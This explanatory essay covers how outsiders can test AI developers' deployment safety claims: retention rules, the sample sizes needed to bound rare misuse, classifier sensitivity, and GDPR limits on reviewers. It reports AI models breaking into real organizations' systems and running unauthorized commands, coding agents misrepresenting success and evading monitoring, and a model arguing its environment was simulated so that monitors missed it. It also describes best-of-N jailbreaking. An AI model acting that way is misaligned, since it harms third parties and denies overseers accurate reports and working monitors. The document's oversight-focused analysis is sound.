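# User privacy and outside review of AI deployment data

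## Deployment data and the safety claims that rest on them

Companies that release AI models make claims about how those models behave in public use. A developer may state that almost nobody gets help with weapons from its chatbot, or that its filters check every message. The best evidence for or against such claims is deployment data, the records created when people use a released model. These include conversations, the labels that automated filters give them, and the company's actions against accounts. Most of this evidence is private. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and paste in their employers' contracts, and privacy law and the companies' own promises keep the text from nearly all outsiders. Outside review of deployment data is the attempt to test a developer's safety claims without exposing its users.

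### The safety case

Developers increasingly present such claims in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which introduced them in 1965. Fields including health care and high-rise building safety adopted them later. The British defence ministry's definition, quoted in the paper, ties the argument to one particular use of the system and to its "operating environment", which for a chatbot is mostly its users.

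Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues think that work on AI safety cases has adopted the term but omitted much of the method. They point out that aircraft engineers base the claim that a system is safe on decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many, whereas AI safety cases tend to rely on tests of the finished model at release. In the older industries, the case also stays open until the system is retired. AI developers may not be able to meet all of that standard, since nobody designs a language model part by part as an engineer designs a turbine. It is harder to dispute that the case should stay open after release, because a case that closes on release day contains no deployment data.

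Nobody can test some of these claims before release, because they depend on what real users do. A developer can measure what a model is able to do and how often it refuses testers' prompts, but not how many users will ask how to make a nerve agent, how they will disguise the request, or how many will get an answer. Attackers also spread their work across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes one such technique, best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. An espionage campaign may consist of requests that each look like ordinary office work.

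### What one conversation leaves behind

Suppose a company's employee asks Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, how a certain toxin damages cells. The company uses the model through Anthropic's API, which lets the company's software send requests to Anthropic's. The earliest record comes from a classifier, a model that labels conversations, for example as prohibited or permitted. The classifier runs during the exchange, produces a score, and can block the answer.

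Then there is the text itself. Fable 5.2 is on the list in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a designation for models whose capabilities create elevated risk if someone misuses them, and Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for these models for at least 30 days by default. During that window automated systems can compare the exchange with others, from the same account and from different ones. By default no employee can read it. If the systems flag it, one of a small group of approved staff may open it, and a log that they cannot alter records the visit. If they decide that the question broke the rules, Anthropic can act against the account, which leaves a dated decision. (For a toxicology firm, the file would more likely end with a note about a false alarm.)

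Developers describe a few cases of harmful use, and how they responded, in misuse reports. Anthropic (2026) published one in September that covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and gives internal labels for the groups behind them. It includes attempts to estimate uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor did with AI than without. The company chooses which cases to publish, so the number of cases doesn't show how much misuse occurred.

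Everything else is due to be deleted, on a schedule that varies by product. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the periods for consumer accounts. Anthropic's wording for business use has changed. In June 2026, Anthropic promised in *How long do you store my organization's data?* to delete API text within 30 days. By November, according to its *API and data retention*, the company did not retain conversation text by default, except for Covered Models. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use, which can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs.

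| Traffic | Ordinary conversation text | What the developer may keep longer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | In the user's history; gone from storage within 30 days of the user deleting it | De-identified text up to 5 years if the user allows training; flagged text up to 2 years; classifier scores for flagged chats up to 7 years |
| Claude API, Covered Models | 30 days by default | Flagged text up to 2 years |
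| Claude API, other models | Not kept by default (November 2026 wording) | Flagged text up to 2 years |
| Claude API under zero retention | Not stored once the customer has the answer | Flagged text up to 2 years |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Logs that the law requires, or that OpenAI needs to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API under zero retention | Left out of the abuse-monitoring logs | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |

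Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years and deletes most of its other API traffic within a month. This is good for privacy but makes outside review harder. A reviewer (a person or body outside the developer that tests its safety claims) may want to know a classifier's sensitivity, meaning the share of truly harmful conversations that it flags. To work that out, the reviewer has to find the harmful conversations that the classifier missed, but most unflagged API conversations are gone after a month. Consumer chats are kept longer, unless users clear their history.

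### Traffic that leaves no text with the developer

Under a zero data retention contract, the developer does not store a business customer's prompts or the model's answers after returning the answers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, this arrangement has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. The developer still retains a little data under these contracts, as the table shows.

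Anthropic tried requiring data retention for its strongest models. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 with mandatory 30-day retention, arguing that a system that checks each interaction separately and then discards it will miss campaigns spread over many sessions and accounts. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, health-care providers and law firms couldn't adopt the model on those terms, and that Microsoft restricted internal use. OpenAI announced an alternative in August, and by early September Anthropic had dropped the requirement.

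OpenAI and Anthropic now both propose to leave the stored text under the customer's control. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* introduces a system that sends flags straight to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. While that system rolls out, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications, though real-time classifiers still check that traffic.

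Under this arrangement, customers hold the evidence, so a reviewer testing a claim about all of a developer's traffic would have to ask each bank and hospital for its part. The developer could not tell from an alert's category and severity whether the alert had been correct. Cloud providers also hold some of the evidence, because the retained text stays in their environment when customers use Covered Models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform.

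OpenAI reserves an exception that it calls Safety Retention. After written notice, it can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag. This helps OpenAI investigate a customer it already suspects, but it doesn't provide a random sample of other customers' data.

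### Four claims and the records that would test them

Claims about deployment can sound alike and still need quite different evidence.

To test the claim that harmful use is rare, a reviewer needs a random sample of all conversations, flagged and unflagged, and a reliable total from which to calculate the rate. A count of flags is not enough, because a low count is equally consistent with little harmful use and with a classifier that misses most harmful conversations.

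The claim that safeguards cover all traffic means that every request passes through the classifier. A useful record for checking this compares the number of requests the model served on each route with the number the classifier processed on that route. A reviewer could do most of this check without reading any conversations, provided that somebody has listed all the routes.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which drew on the company's August Risk Report. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so eleven months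 of classifier records did not show the problem. When Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, it had not considered these platforms a possible source of risk.

Because the platforms had stored the text rather than operating under zero retention, Anthropic could later run another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every human message from the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had possible dual uses. To the extent that Sonnet 5's labels are reliable, this is fairly reassuring about those contractors. The check provides little evidence about other routes,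 and Anthropic concluded that further gaps of this sort, still unknown to it, had become more likely.

Checking the claim that a developer catches violations and acts on them takes two kinds of evidence. Dated records of the flag, the staff member's decision and the action against the account can show that the developer acted. To check that it catches violations, a reviewer again needs evidence of those it missed. The Next Web described another incident from the same Risk Report, in which Anthropic responded quickly to a violation it had not caught itself. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, within 90 minutes of learning about it. The route had been open for several weeks, and for roughly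 two of them it had given access to Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. A log of response times would include the 90 minutes but not the weeks before Anthropic learned of the access.

The last claim is that the model behaves in use as it did in tests. To check it, a reviewer needs whole sessions. The reviewer also needs the instructions, tools and filters in force at the time, because a developer can change these after testing without changing the model. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after its user tells it to stop. Such a failure may appear only late in a long task, so a single exchange saved from the middle could look fine. It may also occur in ordinary work, where nobody is attempting anything forbidden and a misuse classifier is unlikely to flag the session. Checking this claim therefore depends more than checking the others on text from ordinary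 users, who have the strongest reason to expect that no stranger will read it.

### Who reviews, and how deeply

Several kinds of people do outside review. Auditors check a developer's claims against a standard. Evaluators test models and assess the arguments that developers base on the results. Regulators can demand records where the law allows it. Vetted researchers, usually academics, study data they had to apply for. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with nearly the same access as an employee.

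METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done some of the best-known reviews. For its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text redacted from the public version and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) later reviewed the section on automated research and development in the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses how far its systems pose catastrophic risks. METR produced two versions of this review, one based on the text as first received and one that accounted for expected corrections. Access to an unredacted argument is valuable, but it does not include the underlying conversations.

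For the August report, Anthropic gave a Claude model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it look for omissions and misstatements in the draft. After 24 minutes, Mythos 5 returned a review that called the draft largely faithful but one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", The Next Web reported. Few outsiders get such broad access, but the reviewer was Anthropic's own product.

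How much a review can establish depends heavily on what the reviewer is allowed to see. A January 2026 proposal for auditing the most advanced AI companies turns this into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

| Level | Length of review | Access most relevant to deployment | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | API access to several model versions; company statements and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
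| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs; past incidents; safety cases; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, ongoing | Detailed logs; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any area | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

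Auditors first see samples of logs at AAL-2, the proposers' near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-1, which they recommend as the general baseline, an auditor can probe the model and its filters directly but must rely on the company's account of what happens in real traffic. Even at AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The proposers estimate that a review would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2, and that the higher levels would cost several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if investment came promptly.

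### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a developer's models handle 300 million conversations in a quarter, and the developer claims that at most 1 in 1,000,000 of them gave a user prohibited help with weapons. The claim would be true even if 300 conversations gave such help.

Suppose also that traffic is steady and the developer deletes unflagged text after 30 days. A reviewer who arrives on the last day of a 90-day quarter can sample from about 100 million conversations, because the developer has deleted the other 200 million, except for the flagged ones. The developer can hand over its file of confirmed violations for the whole quarter. If the file contains 200 cases, the true number might be 210, which would confirm the claim, or 2,000.

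## How much data a reviewer needs to test a claim about rare misuse

Narrowing that range requires reading conversations that the classifier passed as harmless, not just the developer's file of confirmed violations. The rarer the claimed event, the more conversations someone must read, and for a one-in-a-million event the number is very large.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the reviewer draws n conversations at random from the whole quarter, reads them all and finds no prohibited weapons help. Bland explains in *Detecting a single event* that the best estimate of the rate is then zero, but that this estimate is uncertain and the usual standard error is useless for a count of zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) similarly warned surgeons that a run of operations without a complication doesn't mean the complication cannot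 happen, and that they should quote the highest complication rate compatible with the run.

That worst rate takes a few lines of algebra, which Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, sets out. If the true rate is p, one random conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The reviewer wants the largest p that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time:

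(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of misuse at about 3/n after n readings that find no misuse.

In the running example, setting 3/n equal to the claimed rate of 1 in 1,000,000 gives n = 3 million, so a reviewer would have to read 3 million conversations and find none harmful. At a minute each, that would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. A reviewer with two weeks might read 5,000. If none were harmful, the upper bound on the rate would be 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. Up to 180,000 of the quarter's 300 million conversations could then be harmful, compared with 300 at the claimed rate.

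The required sample of 3 million hardly depends on how much traffic the developer has. A reviewer would need about the same sample to test the same claimed rate at a company with ten times as many conversations.

Three million is also close to a best case, because it assumes that the sample contains no harmful conversations. Finding just one raises the requirement to about 4.7 million readings. A developer whose claim is true could therefore easily fail the test. If the quarter contained 150 harmful conversations, half of what the claim allows, a random sample of 3 million would include 1.5 of them on average and would include none only about 22% of the time.

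The rule also assumes that the reader recognizes every harmful conversation. A reader who catches four in five must read 3.75 million conversations without finding harm, instead of 3 million. The reviewer also has to sample individual conversations, not accounts. Reading a thousand conversations from each of 3,000 accounts adds up to 3 million but gives much weaker evidence. Harmful conversations probably cluster in a few accounts, and the sample could easily miss all of those.

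Small samples work well for common behavior. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, from a public dataset and the traffic of the research group Transluce. Around 2% of sessions had severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success, and around 2% had severe cases of agents evading monitoring. That is about 170 sessions for each behavior, enough to estimate a rate, and the study didn't require asking a developer for its logs. The sessions are not a random sample of any one developer's traffic, so the 2% may not carry over. For the weapons claim, finding no harm in 8,600 sessions would still be consistent with about 105,000 harmful conversations in the quarter.

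### What the flagged conversations leave out

A human team cannot read millions of conversations, so it might read only those the classifier flagged. If staff review these without mistakes and confirm 240 harmful conversations, the total number of harmful conversations is 240 divided by the classifier's sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Harmful conversations in total | Claim of at most 300 |
|---|---|---|
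| 95% | 253 | True |
| 80% | 300 | Just true |
| 60% | 400 | False |
| 30% | 800 | False |

The verdict depends on the sensitivity, and nobody can learn that by reading the 240 again more carefully.

Flagging more conversations raises sensitivity but also brings in more harmless ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude replies with the kind of harm involved, whether it refused, a priority score for human review and a sentence of explanation. The method's false-positive rate is 1%. In the running example, that would mean flagging about 3 million harmless conversations along with a few hundred harmful ones, so staff would have to use the priority scores to choose what to read and leave most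 of the flagged conversations unread.

Later filters also lose cases. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) discusses the pipeline Anthropic uses to monitor its own employees' use of Claude. The pipeline's second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the reported tests it also discarded most of the true positives. Researchers then read around 50 of the remaining records a week. The table should therefore report the sensitivity of the whole chain, including the last human reader.

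A developer can compare two classifiers to get a figure that resembles sensitivity. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Suppose classifier A catches 240 real cases and classifier B catches 200, with 160 caught by both. A has caught 80% of B's cases, and if it also caught 80% of all real cases, the total would be 300. But this estimate works only if conversations that get past B are no more likely than others to get past A. A well-disguised request will probably get past both, in which case the true total is above 300. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so any count based on those methods alone was too low.

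### Looking for the cases the classifier missed

The direct way to find missed cases is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. With 240 cases already confirmed, the developer's claim is true only if the classifier missed at most 60. To show that, a reviewer would have to read 3 × 300 million ÷ 60, or 15 million, conversations and find no misuse in any of them. This is five times the earlier figure because the claim allows 300 cases in total, and only 60 of those remain.

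It also intrudes on users' privacy more than the other methods do. If there were 60 missed cases, a sample of 15 million conversations would contain about three of them. For each one, the reviewer would read about 5 million innocent conversations from people who had given no reason for suspicion.

A reviewer can read fewer conversations by sampling where missed cases are most likely to be. Suppose software picks out the 1% of unflagged conversations that touch on weapons, toxins or pathogens. If all the missed cases are among those 3 million, reading 150,000 of them without finding misuse is enough. But an attacker might describe a nerve agent as a pesticide problem, or split the request into routine chemistry questions. Those conversations may fall into the other 99%, and checking that group requires the original sample size. The smaller sample would also draw disproportionately on conversations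 from toxicologists, medical students and people frightened that they have been poisoned.

Another way to protect users' privacy is to have a model read the records and show people only what it finds suspicious. A model can read millions of records, but the test then depends on how much of the misuse it catches, and the text it reads can mislead it. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of Claude models breaking into real systems during security exercises, the monitors that read the model's reasoning missed one of the three main incidents. In that record, Claude Mythos 5 had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted the argument.

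A reviewer can test a classifier without users' data by writing conversations that are definitely harmful and counting how many it flags. This needs far fewer conversations than a random search. If the true sensitivity is s, the classifier catches all of k test cases with probability sᵏ. Since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04, a classifier that catches 14 out of 14 has a sensitivity above 80% with 95% confidence. To show a sensitivity above 95% with the same confidence, it must catch 59 out of 59. *Rule of three and the Chebyshev inequality* (2023) notes that the rule of three also applies when all n trials succeed, giving a lower bound of about 1 − 3/n on the success rate.

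Anthropic has published a test of this kind. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to build a classifier that detects conversations about making them. Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests on synthetic conversations, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful queries with no false positives. At that detection rate, the 240 confirmed cases in the running example would imply about 253 in total, which would comfortably support the claim.

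It is doubtful that the classifier's test results apply to real conversations. The agency drew up its list of warning signs during a year of red-teaming, and Anthropic used synthetic prompts based on that work both to train the classifier and to test it, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Experts who invent a dangerous conversation may write something more explicit than a real attacker would, and attackers adapt once they learn what gets blocked. The test produced no false positives, but by the rule of three, if the classifier flagged none of 200 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 4.5 million false alarms in 300 million conversations.

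Test cases and random samples therefore fail in different places. With a few dozen good test cases, a reviewer can learn how the classifier handles the attacks that the reviewer has thought of. Unknown attacks will turn up only in real traffic, and at these rates only in an enormous amount of it. A sensible reviewer would probably run the test cases first, since a classifier that misses many of them has already failed and nobody's conversations need to be read. (Published totals would spare users too, though minimum group sizes and deliberately added noise can hide the difference between 300 cases and 400.)

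### Who draws the sample, and from which list

These calculations hold only if the conversations are drawn at random from a complete list. A developer that chooses the conversations itself can leave out the awkward ones, and even an honest developer will tend to choose those that are easiest to reach. One remedy is for the developer to fix the list of conversation identifiers before the reviewer generates the random numbers used to select from it. The developer then has to produce the selected conversations, and the reviewer can count any that are missing.

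Published misuse cases are far from a random sample of deployment data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. It adds that, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, none involved the Fable or Mythos models. That doesn't show that people rarely misuse those models, because a selection of notable cases has no denominator, meaning the total number of conversations from which they came.

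Deletion also leaves fewer conversations to sample. A reviewer who can sample only the last month of a quarter has to assume the first two months were similar to make any claim about them. The developer could avoid this by setting aside a random 1% of each day's conversations before deleting the rest, which would yield the 3 million for the quarter. But those 3 million conversations, nearly all of them harmless, would be kept past their normal deletion date.

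Zero-retention traffic is missing from the list. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported in November that Anthropic's system for leaving such conversations in the customer's own cloud had entered public beta. Suppose a tenth of the traffic in the running example, 30 million conversations, is stored this way. The reviewer could read all of the other 270 million, find no misuse, and still not know whether the claim is true, because a rate of 11 per million in the missing tenth would make it false.

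The unit of counting matters for the same reason. If 300 million conversations average ten exchanges each, they contain 3 billion exchanges. A rate of one harmful exchange per million then allows 3,000 harmful exchanges, which could come from 3,000 different conversations. The reviewer and developer need to agree on the unit before counting.

### The contractor platforms as missing traffic

Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not filter traffic on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months. This left a large gap in coverage, and the classifiers' sensitivity on those 133 million exchanges was zero.

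A gap like this lowers the sensitivity of the whole system without changing the results of tests on the classifier itself. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations wherever it runs, but a tenth of all harmful conversations arrive by a route where it doesn't run. Overall sensitivity is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The estimated total based on 240 confirmed cases rises from 300 to 333, and a claim that had narrowly passed now fails. A reviewer with test cases would notice the gap only by sending some of them through the overlooked route.

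Anthropic's Risk Report, as described by The Next Web, gives only limited assurance that the people on the uncovered route were unlikely to cause harm. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even people seeking the better-known chemical and biological weapons. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. According to a footnote in the report, a malicious person could probably have got hired before April 2026, and a red-teaming job would have given them what they needed.

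That footnote helps in interpreting Anthropic's later check of the stored text. Sonnet 5 had marked 378 of the contractors' red-teaming transcripts as high risk, and staff read only 30 of them. By the rule of three, finding no problems in 30 transcripts is consistent with problems in about a tenth of the 378. Red-teaming is also the work in which a genuine attempt to get weapons help would look most like an assignment. Anthropic gives other reasons for thinking the gap very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, including that most of the conversations were short. Still, reading the remaining 348 would have taken modest effort and given stronger evidence.

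### The search that missed a batch of transcripts

Anthropic ran into the problem of incomplete lists again in 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems, and dated the earliest to April.

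The list of runs was incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to save time finding the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewing the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have uncovered this incident, because its transcript wasn't among them.

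Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subagents, which are models that carry out parts of a task for another model. A first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

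This is much better evidence than the July scan, mainly because the list was over 3,000 times as long. It is harder to say how sensitive the search was. It found all four known incidents, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would do so about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so an unfamiliar kind of incident would have been a harder test.

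The result also depends on what counts as severe. In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases from testing and internal work in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). For example, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases significantly less severe than the four break-ins and said they had minimal real-world impact, so they don't contradict its September finding. But a reviewer who had asked for the number of unauthorized actions would have wanted them counted, so reviewers should settle the definition before the search.

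User privacy does not explain the missed incident. The records were mostly from tests and training, and according to the July account, the cybersecurity tests ran on infrastructure with no access to customer data. Anthropic was free to read the transcripts but didn't have a complete list of them. The list improved when staff had to prepare material for an outsider. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR now has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks.

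## What privacy law and company promises allow a reviewer to see

Anthropic's test transcripts contained little customer data, so privacy law hardly affected what METR could read. But a developer that wants to show a reviewer conversations with real users has to comply with privacy law and keep the promises it made when those users signed up. Europe's rules are the strictest, and they cover people in the EU even when the developer is American.

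### What European law requires before anyone reads a conversation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 4 counts consultation as processing, alongside collection, storage and disclosure, so a reviewer who only reads conversations on a screen, in a secure room and without taking notes, is still processing any personal data in them. These restrictions still help, because several of the GDPR's tests depend on how well the developer protects the data.

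Suppose the reviewer in the running example wants to read 5,000 conversations from users in France and Germany. These are almost certainly personal data for the developer, because it holds the users' account details and people often name themselves, their colleagues or their doctors in the text.

The developer therefore needs a legal basis, and Article 6 lists six. One is consent, but people who want help with weapons would refuse it, which would bias the sample. Another is a legal obligation, but it must come from EU or member-state law, so an audit duty in an American statute doesn't qualify. (EU law does give vetted researchers access to some data from the largest online platforms.) Most voluntary reviews would probably have to rely on a third basis, legitimate interests. The developer must show that the review serves a genuine interest and that reading the conversations is necessary for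 it, and must weigh that interest against the users' interests.

Necessity is hard to show when a reviewer wants to check a claim about rare misuse. Reading real conversations is unnecessary if totals or invented test cases would settle the question. If they wouldn't, 5,000 conversations are still far too few to test the weapons claim, and reading the 3 million that could test it would be much harder to defend as proportionate. Reading 5,000 would be easier to justify for a claim about common behavior, such as how often an agent misreports its success.

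The new use must also be compatible with the developer's original purpose for collecting the data. Under Article 6, this depends on how closely the purposes are linked, what users would expect, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards apply. A developer that already scans conversations for abuse can reasonably argue that checking the scanner is a closely related purpose. The argument is weaker if a reviewer wants to study, for example, how the model gives relationship advice.

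Sensitive data may be the hardest part. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and some other matters unless a specific exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, as well as research and substantial public interest where EU or national law provides for them, but not legitimate interests. A random sample of chatbot conversations will include people's illnesses. Software could remove conversations about health before the reviewer sees the sample, but it would also remove many conversations about poisons and pathogens, which a reviewer checking a claim about weapons most needs to see.

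If the reviewer works outside the EU, the GDPR's rules on international transfers apply as well. The destination country needs a formal finding that its protection is adequate, or the parties need another safeguard, such as standard contractual clauses. Opening a file remotely from California can count as a transfer even if the file never leaves a server in Dublin. Meeting these requirements is mostly paperwork for a large auditing firm, but it could be a serious burden for an academic with two assistants.

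When the developer collects users' data, it must tell them who will receive it, or at least what kinds of recipients will. The EU's highest court examined this duty in a case about an outside firm that received comments without the commenters' names.

### The coded comments sent to Deloitte

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular and wrote down or converted its investors' holdings. It asked the consultancy Deloitte to assess whether shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. It then invited them to comment on its preliminary decision and Deloitte's valuation.

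People who registered to comment had to prove who they were. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) kept those documents apart from the comments, and the staff who processed the comments could not see them. The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people, most of them duplicates, and gave each comment a random 33-digit code so that it could later prove it had considered every one. In June 2019 it gave Deloitte the 1,104 comments that concerned the valuation, through a secure server open to a limited number of Deloitte's staff. Only the SRB could connect a code to a person.

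Five complaints followed because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people. In 2023 the EU's General Court annulled that finding, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

On 4 September 2025, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*, the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the General Court's judgment. The case fell under a regulation for EU institutions, but the Court said the regulation's definition of personal data must be read the same way as the GDPR's. It held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so the European Data Protection Supervisor did not have to analyse the content, purpose and effect of each comment to establish that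 link.

The SRB was partly right about identifiability. The Court said that coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, in which case the data are not personal for that recipient. It rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data are always personal as long as somebody holds the key. Coded data are not personal for a recipient who can't undo the coding or identify people in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other information. A means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take so much time, money and labor that the real risk is insignificant.

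The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. That duty arises when an organization collects data, partly so that people can decide whether to hand it over. The Court therefore considered whether the SRB could identify people at the time of collection. The SRB could identify every author, so it should have named Deloitte as a possible recipient, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them.

The Court of Justice rejected the SRB's argument that the comments were not personal data, but it did not decide whether Deloitte could in fact have identified anyone. It sent a remaining argument about good administration back to the General Court, and the parties then withdrew the case. The Court of Justice's reading of the law still guides regulators, so Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court* goes too far in concluding that this left no binding judgment.

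### Applying the judgment to an AI reviewer

A developer could copy the SRB's arrangement fairly closely by replacing account names with random codes, keeping the key, and giving a few approved reviewers access through a secure server. The codes would let the reviewers check that the developer had handed over every conversation in the random sample, much as the SRB's codes let it account for every comment.

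The text is harder to anonymize. Banco Popular's investors gave short answers to seven questions about a valuation, but a chatbot user may paste in a CV, mention a daughter's school and describe a rare disease in one session. A reviewer with a search engine could identify some of these users without the key, as others have identified people in supposedly anonymous datasets. A contract forbidding the reviewer to try would reduce the risk, but a promise between two companies might count for less than the barriers the Court gave as examples, which were legal prohibition and practical impossibility. The Court also considers available technology, and a search that was too laborious in 2019 may be easy for an AI agent now.

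The result may also depend on whether the reviewer works for the developer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, applies the judgment in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026. Under the draft, an entity that processes data on another's behalf must judge from the other's perspective whether people can be identified. If a shop sends customer records to an agency for analysis, the records are personal data for the agency too, because the shop can identify the customers. An independent institute that receives coded patient records from a hospital and decides on its own research judges from its own perspective.

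An AI auditor that runs analyses to the developer's specification resembles the agency, while one that chooses its own questions and methods is more like the institute, even if the developer pays its fee. The hospital in the EDPB's example never gets its data back, but an AI reviewer who finds a weapons conversation the developer missed will want to tell the developer which account it came from. Reporting a code to the developer, which holds the key, could weaken the claim that the records are anonymous in the reviewer's hands, because the two would then be cooperating to act against a particular person.

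The claim gets weaker as a reviewer gets more access. An embedded evaluator who can open the developer's account database can undo the coding, so the conversations are plainly personal data for that evaluator. The evaluator may still read them, but all of the GDPR's conditions apply.

Whether data are personal has to be judged separately for each recipient. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that coded data should be treated as personal when they go to third parties who can reasonably identify the people concerned. A reviewer who runs the sample through another company's AI model passes it to a third party, and one who publishes an excerpt passes that excerpt to the public. In an earlier case about a press release that didn't name its subject, the Court asked whether the public could work out who it was, including by searching the internet. The EDPB points out in its draft that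 the release was meant for journalists, some of them skilled investigators. So a transcript may be anonymous in a reviewer's files but become personal data when an excerpt appears in the reviewer's report.

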